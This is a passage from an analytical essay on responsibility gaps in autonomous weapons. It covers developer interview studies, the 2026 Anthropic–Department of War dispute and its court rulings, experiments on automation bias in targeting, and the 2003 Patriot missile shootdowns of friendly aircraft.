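Their reasons varied with their place in the chain. Those who made general-purpose tools saw no particular use to worry about. One compared the work to building pipe-making equipment, and did not see how the builder could stop a customer from using it to make gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the framework he had borrowed. He left any bias in the translations to the next engineer, who he assumed would know about such things, and said that final responsibility lay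 with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus heard such remarks as statements of fact rather than excuses.

People who worked on finished products could see harm more easily, but companies could still keep them away from users. A technical lead whose company builds virtual-reality services for defence clients said that programme managers act as a buffer, which lets him turn a blind eye to certain social aspects of the work. His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of conversations with customers, and he approved. He also worried that flaws in the code would make the company look bad. Widder and Nafus found that concern for reputation was one of the things that still connected developers to what happened further down the chain.

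A third interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that even developers committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users. One respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, took a more personal view because they felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

### From civilian software to weapons

Few of these interviewees worked in defence. Apart from the technical lead, Orr and Davis's sample included one academic who builds autonomous weapons. This person cited just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how it is right to fight, as the framework for work in the field. That framework sets a standard for the weapon, but we cannot tell from it whether the person building it expects to answer for a particular strike.

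Weapons engineers may well feel more answerable than the other developers. Someone who builds a whole munition cannot plausibly claim, as the toolmakers did, to have no particular use in mind. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* also found that developers think of harm mainly as physical harm and feel more personally responsible when their system could cause it. Some refuse the work altogether. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project halted. Orr and Davis call this case a "neat and tidy anomaly".

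Other differences, however, give a weapons engineer a better reason than the translation engineer to think that the use is someone else's business. Armed forces are more secretive than most customers, and military practice already assigns the decision to attack to a commander. The civilian findings probably apply best to people who make components, such as a classifier or a general language model, because their position is much the same whoever the final customer is.

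The interviews support only part of the programmer–commander case. The researchers spoke to developers, so they could not establish whether users accepted the responsibility developers left to them. Some later work describes chains in which nobody accepts it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another, and *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the dilution of accountability within and between organisations among the conditions that make AI unaccountable. These chains are closer to the looser version of the case, in which each side thinks the other is responsible. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on Widder and Nafus for a narrower point, that people take responsibility only for the components they control directly.

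Some of the interviewees seem to have lacked understanding as well as answerability. Someone who makes a tool without knowing what system it will go into cannot know its likely effects there. The programmers in the 2018 case know the limits of the finished weapon, but fewer people in a long supply chain have that knowledge.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, took the opposite attitude in 2026. It refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the government calls the Department of War, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude is not a weapon, but a contractor could try to build a model like it into one.

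The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded both uses. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

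Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for such weapons and said the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. The company had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. In an email the month before, he had told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any doubt about the department's military expertise.

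The department said it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting the limits. According to the District Court's order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also worried that people might die if a model refused instructions during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

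On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no plausible basis for treating the company as an adversary. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising official policy. She noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

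The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The two-judge majority held that the second statute requires no bad motive, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

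The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, alter a model once the department had it, or see what the department asked the model to do. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed models. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it.

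On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the court to grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Department of War can continue to exclude Anthropic.

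### Knowledge and public authority

Anthropic claimed a say because it knew the limits of its product. In the truck example, the developers could tell the army that one flagged vehicle in five in a town will be civilian. Whether that is too many depends on the value of the target, the alternatives and the law. Calling a weapon "not reliable enough" therefore combines a measurement with a judgement about acceptable risk. The developers are the authority on the measurement, but officers and elected officials have a much better claim to make the judgement, because they answer to courts, parliaments and voters for the use of force. This objection is even stronger against Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance, because Amodei defended that refusal mainly by appealing to democratic values.

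Still, a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose has not decided how an army fights if the army can buy a substitute elsewhere. The objection is stronger if there is no substitute, or if the supplier can make the product fail during an operation, which is partly why the courts' disagreement about control matters. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. They may learn more than the company about how the model performs military tasks, although they may not know which weaknesses to look for.

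### Whether refusing creates answerability

Amodei wrote as someone who expected people to blame his company for what others did with its product, an expectation most of the interviewed engineers lacked. The company may have gained from it commercially. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces part of an April court order that cites Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app ranked second in the App Store. Commercial motives do not count against answerability, because someone who expects credit or blame for how others use a product has already connected that use with himself.

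However, if a company successfully refuses, the department loses both the product and the people who understand it. If the department then builds an autonomous weapon with another company's model, nobody at Anthropic answers for that weapon, and whether the tracing condition is met depends on people at the other company and in the department. Hegseth said other vendors had raised no concerns, which could mean that they had found no serious limits or that, like many of the interviewees, they had left the matter to the customer.

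If the department instead accepted the restriction and then broke it, the contract might even weaken answerability. Anthropic could not see the use and so could not object to it, and afterwards it could cite the clause as an excuse, much like the translation engineer's remark about the client. Whether the excuse was a good one would depend on whether the company had reason to expect the breach.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, declared that Anthropic had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time to request an exception. An Anthropic employee who understood the model and approved an exception could expect to answer for the result, which would satisfy the tracing condition. But the objection from public authority applies most strongly here, because the employee might know little about the operation, would answer to no military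 superior and could delay an urgent decision. Michael called the arrangement an "approval role" and considered it a risk. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

A developer can be answerable without having a veto. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes keeping regulated users of AI primarily responsible while also taking into account what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under a similar arrangement in the truck example, the developers would answer for whether the town figure reached the commander, and the commander would answer for the launch. To know that the town figure mattered, the developers would have to ask where the army meant to use the munition. Anthropic's experience may discourage such questions. One of its executives questioned Claude's use in a military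 operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael listed this among his reasons for calling the company a risk, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

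## Why commanders who accept responsibility may overestimate the weapon

In the programmer–commander case, the commander accepts that using the weapon is his decision but misjudges how well it works. An officer can make that mistake while taking his duties seriously.

### Saxon's list

Dan Saxon expects autonomous weapons to increase the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite his list of six things a general must assess before deploying one. The table compares these six items with what the commander in the truck example could establish before launch if nobody gave him the town figure.

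| What Saxon's general must consider | What the commander in the truck example can establish |
|---|---|
| The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be present | He knows the range and the warhead, and intelligence can tell him about civilians. He has the wrong figure for accuracy. |
| Whether the weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict in that particular battlespace | He cannot assess this, because it depends on how many of the vehicles flagged in the town are civilian. |
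| Whether the mission or the setting calls for closer human supervision | He cannot assess this properly, because he does not know that errors are more common in towns. |
| Whether he or his staff could deactivate the weapon immediately | He can find out by asking or by trying it, but he may not recognise when he should. |
| Whether the enemy could tamper with the software or take control of it | He has to rely on specialists. |
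| How well the operators are trained in the technology, in operations and in the law | He can check their records, but a course taught entirely in the desert may look complete. |

The commander can still answer every item because he has an accuracy figure from genuine tests and treats it as a fixed property of the weapon, like its range.

### How trust outruns the error rate

Trust in a machine is well calibrated when people rely on it about as much as its error rate in the circumstances warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it more than that. Psychologists call acting on a wrong output an error of commission. An analyst makes one by accepting that a delivery van is an armoured vehicle because the screen labels it as one. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are a particular danger with weapons that need no approval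 for each strike. Staff who could call off the munitions over the town may leave them flying because nothing on the display looks wrong.

A run of successes makes such errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the truck example, a commander who watches 20 attacks in the desert has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.97 to the power of 20). He would be right to conclude that the weapon is reliable in the desert, but the first few attacks in the town may not show him that it is less reliable there. Even with a 20% error rate, there is about a one in three chance that the first five attacks all hit military vehicles. He will discover later mistakes only if someone inspects the wrecks.

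A high confidence figure on the display can mislead him in a similar way. Suppose the software shows "97%" beside every vehicle it flags, because 97% of the vehicles it flagged in the desert tests were military. It would show the same figure in the town, where a flagged vehicle has only an 80% chance of being military.

Commanders under time pressure have less chance to notice any of this, and armies want these systems partly because they are fast. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Maven supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon, but an officer with minutes to decide whether to launch one is unlikely to search a test report for a figure for towns. Saxon adds that the military value of speed may influence how much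 human judgement an army considers necessary.

The commander has seen only one figure, a 3% error rate, and relying on the munition would be reasonable if that figure applied. His belief in it is therefore not itself automation bias. But automation bias could explain why he never asks whether the figure applies, or why he would give too little weight to a warning about towns if he received one.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

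Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. With nothing real at stake, participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer.

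Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience that runs from 0 to 1. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident. The estimate for high scorers is based on fairly few people, because three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31.

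Two other influences were small. Participants changed their answers more often when told that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" than when told it was still in testing, but the difference was less than two percentage points. They also changed their answers about 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

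About half the recommendations were right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, the changes made on an AI's advice corrected an error about 50% of the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot. A background in AI therefore seems to have helped them judge when to follow the advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had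 told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its feedback was random.

Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 people at a university and 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Across all the cases where it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Accuracy could fall below 50% because participants were usually right at first, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen.

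Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could mean the suffering and death of children. Participants seem to have taken this seriously, as they were less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. But nobody was in danger, and the researchers say their task does not resemble real military target identification.

The people who gave in to the robot were also unsure of themselves. In the laboratory, they rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they had changed their answer. The commander in the truck example, by contrast, is confident and wrong. The experiment is closer to his situation in that participants had no record of the robot's mistakes to learn from, because Holbrook and colleagues never told them which answers had been correct.

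Some of this deference may have little to do with machines, because people who are unsure often accept a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, but Horowitz and Kahn did. In their survey, a human analyst described as well trained changed more answers than an AI described the same way. Participants followed the AI more often than the human only when both were still in training.

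### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course and received a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow bad advice. In the easier rounds with an AI, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and background in AI.

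Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended West Point, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier. West Point may also attract or select people who are less easily swayed. In the model, background in AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

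The cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. Trusting well-tested systems more is sensible if the tests match the conditions of use, but it would not protect the commander in the truck example. His munition has been thoroughly tested, so an officer with this habit would trust it when it is used over the town.

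The same experiment also found apparently high distrust of the AI, but the figures are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, which they define here as rejecting correct advice. They say the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the number of trials is close to what one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice. For the cadets, that would be about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials, and the reported count is 516. If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of those who "rejected" correct advice kept an answer that was already right. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

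The cadets' opinions are clearer evidence of caution. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas among the public agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points. The cadets were also more likely than the public to worry about the dangers of AI, although they were more enthusiastic about its benefits.

Working with a machine for months does not necessarily make cadets resist its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with about four million.

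After their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The study shows that a robot can influence cadets about as much as a person can, but not that they trusted the robot too much, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer.

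Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, by contrast, an error in the automated identification system contributed to the deaths of friendly aircrew.

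General scepticism would not solve the commander's problem either, because he needs separate figures for the desert and the town. Suppose he distrusts all manufacturers' figures and assumes that 90% of the munition's flags are correct everywhere. He would expect five mistakes among 50 flagged vehicles, when he should expect 1.5 in the desert and ten in the town. He might then hold back the munition in the desert, where it works well, and send it to the town, where it does not.

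### Deciding once, before launch

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments judged one case at a time and could accept or reject the machine's advice on each. The commander of an autonomous weapon decides once, based on a belief about how the weapon will perform on all the targets it may encounter. No participant had to form such a belief or judge whether test results from one place would hold in another. The experiments make it plausible that commanders overestimate the weapon, but we cannot infer from them how often real commanders do.

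The experiments also provide little evidence about staff who watch a weapon after launch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Someone supervising munitions over a town has to notice a problem without such a prompt.

The participants had little or no experience of command. Real commanders have years of practice, along with intelligence officers and legal advisers who may question a decision and catch the mistake. But these advisers might make the same mistake if everyone has read the same desert figure. Real danger could make an officer check more carefully, or the stress could make him check less. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

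Heavy reliance on a machine may also be a matter of policy. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior leaders, not bias in the individual operator. They cite a Washington Post report on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to check its recommendations were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. A commander who knowingly accepts a high error rate is not overestimating the weapon, though he may be acting wrongly.

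### Whether machines weaken the sense of responsibility

The commander described so far does not understand the weapon but accepts responsibility for the attack. If working through a machine makes him feel that the attack is not really his, he may stop accepting responsibility too. The developers would then understand the weapon, but nobody would expect to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this possibility seriously, and cite earlier work suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results.

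Psychologists distinguish feeling responsible from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing something through one's own action. They can ask people about either directly, but they can also measure the sense of agency implicitly. For example, they can ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they acted voluntarily.

Salatino and colleagues used both approaches in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). According to the preprint, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, depending on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. As in the other experiments, the attacks were simulated. The cadets' explicit responsibility fell when they worked with either of two AIs, but their implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult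 situations. These results need not conflict, because the first concerns the presence of an AI and the second concerns the difficulty of the decision.

A cadet can feel less responsible for a strike while knowing that a court martial would hold him to account, so the fall in explicit responsibility does not show that the cadets lost answerability. The result raises more concern about their motivation to prevent harm. An officer who expects an investigation but does not feel that the strike is his own may put his paperwork in order without ever asking about towns.

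People may also use a machine partly because it lets them feel less responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. So were people with more concern for others, perhaps because they found a selfish decision harder to make alone. This suggests that being conscientious does not stop people from passing responsibility to a machine, although sharing out money is very different from launching a weapon, and an officer may have no choice about which system he uses.

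Military institutions may have the opposite effect. Devitt (2022) warns that people who make targeting decisions with AI may become detached from those decisions, but also that society is likely to punish the operators when something goes wrong. Operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they could barely control. An officer who knows this has good reason to expect to be held to account, and may want to check the weapon more carefully, although he would have to know to ask about towns.

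## How knowledge of a weapon's limits gets lost between its developers and its users

In the truck example, the developers know that only 80% of the vehicles the munition flags in towns are military, but the commander does not. The figure can get lost without anyone hiding it, because it has to pass through several documents and people to reach him, and most of those people have a reason to shorten what they pass on.

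### From the test report to the launch

The testers are the first to know how accurate the munition is in each setting. Suppose it flagged 1,000 vehicles in the desert, of which 970 were military, and 100 in towns, of which 80 were military. An annex to the test report gives both results, but the summary gives only the overall result of 1,050 out of 1,100, or 95.5%. Every number is correct, but someone who reads only the summary will think the munition is right about 95% of the time in every setting, when in towns it was right 80% of the time. Anyone can check for this loss by seeing whether the summary gives the result for the worst setting as well as the average.

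An official then decides whether the army should accept the munition. The contract does not mention towns, so the munition passes. Even an official who reads the annex may decide that training can deal with towns later. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how warnings about the US Army's Patriot missile system often disappeared in this way. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, and MANPRINT is the army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. If a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. If the test exposes a weakness in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but believes it cannot require a plan from them. Hawley found that most of the Patriot problems classed as training issues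 never received any attention. In the truck example, the warning sign would be an acceptance document that mentions towns but names nobody who has to act.

The manual's writers may keep the warning but drop the number, perhaps because the number is secret and the manual is not. Poor manuals also leave users to invent their own ways of working. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, investigators criticised the technical documentation for the ship's navigation system. The captain did not understand some of the system's automated functions and had got used to running it in a backup mode without the built-in safeguards. To test the munition's manual, the army could give it to an officer who has never seen the test report and ask how many of 50 flagged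 vehicles in a town are likely to be civilian.

Instructors usually know only what is in the manual, and their firing range may be in a desert. Their students can pass the course by carrying out the launch routine correctly. If "don't launch" is never the right answer in an exercise, students probably do not learn the figure for the weapon's performance in towns.

An officer who did learn the figure may have changed jobs by the time the commander needs it. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Patriot units in which routine transfers rarely left people in one position long enough to become competent. At the briefing before the attack, a staff officer has only a few minutes to cover the target, the weather, the enemy and the weapon. Someone could check whether the commander knows the figure by asking him how many mistakes he expects among 50 flagged vehicles.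 An answer of "one or two" instead of "ten" would show that he does not.

The person launching the weapon has to remember the figure for its limits and recognise that it applies. Investigators can later establish what that person relied on only if he recorded it.

The figure passes from the test report to the acceptance decision, then to the manual, the course, the briefing and finally the launch decision. If each of these five handovers has a 90% chance of preserving it, the figure reaches the launch decision only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5). For it to get there 95% of the time, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time. This assumes that the figure has only one route to the commander. A commander who received the annex himself, or could telephone the testers, would not depend on all the people in between.

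Developers also need to know how the army uses the weapon. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The official report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, attributed the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours. *Machine Failing* adds that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. If a crew member had told the specialists about the long running times, or the specialists had told crews to restart the computer regularly, the battery might have worked.

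### What the army knew about Patriot

Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that early studies, including his own, found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

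The warning had therefore reached the users, but they later stopped heeding it. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The army was very pleased with the results. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot had shot none down. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated command and urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training. He did not persuade them, and his project ended that year.

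According to Hawley, a later series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. *Machine Failing* cites Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, as saying more specifically that testers had found Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The developers had not corrected the fault, and the trainers had not taught operators about it.

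The designers relied on operators to catch such mistakes, but nobody had tested whether operators could. Meanwhile, crews learned what Hawley calls a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An army board later criticised their training for teaching drills by rote instead of judgement. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

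### The shootdowns of March and April 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they had about 60 Patriot units in the region. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days but only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but two of the eleven American Patriot engagements destroyed friendly aircraft.

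These figures resemble those for the munition in the town. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those two mistakes made up 18% of the system's eleven engagements. An officer who heard only the first figure would have little idea how far to trust the system when it reported a target.

At 2.48 on the morning of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the board of inquiry's findings, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The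 crew fired in self-defence, and their missile instantly killed both men aboard the Tornado. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of its flight path and partly because it sent no identification reply. The programmed criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fell within them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. Engineers knew how broad the criteria were, and intelligence officers presumably knew which missiles Iraq had, but nobody seems to have combined the two.

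The Tornado did not reply because its identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Patriot could also use a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not accounted for the Patriot positions.

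The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew who knew that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles would have had a reason to wait, although waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

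Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close range. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

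The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found an American F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, died on his way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they launched nothing more in that war.

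### Who answered for the deaths

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and not been negligent. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody faced charges or discipline. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

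The inquiry into White's death was less favourable to the soldiers. It found that they had broken standard launch procedures, although the published summary gave no details. Hawley reports that an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. In the end, a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

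None of these findings names a developer, tester or trainer who had to answer for the deaths. Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders, but he wanted to improve practice rather than assign blame. Other inquiries have concentrated on the users. *Machine Failing* notes that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's combat system. After the McCain collision, the navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody responsible for the software.

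### How well Patriot fits the programmer–commander case

The Tornado's loss resembles the 2018 example. People who had developed or tested Patriot knew that it could mistake aircraft for missiles, and they left operators to compensate. The crew saw the decision to fire as their own and trusted the system too much, largely because of how the army had trained them.

The developers' attitude to blame is much harder to establish, because Hawley describes what they assumed about operators' abilities but not whether they expected anyone to hold them to account for a shootdown. Some may have expected it and thought the risk acceptable. If so, they both understood the system and were answerable for it, and there was no responsibility gap of the kind Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

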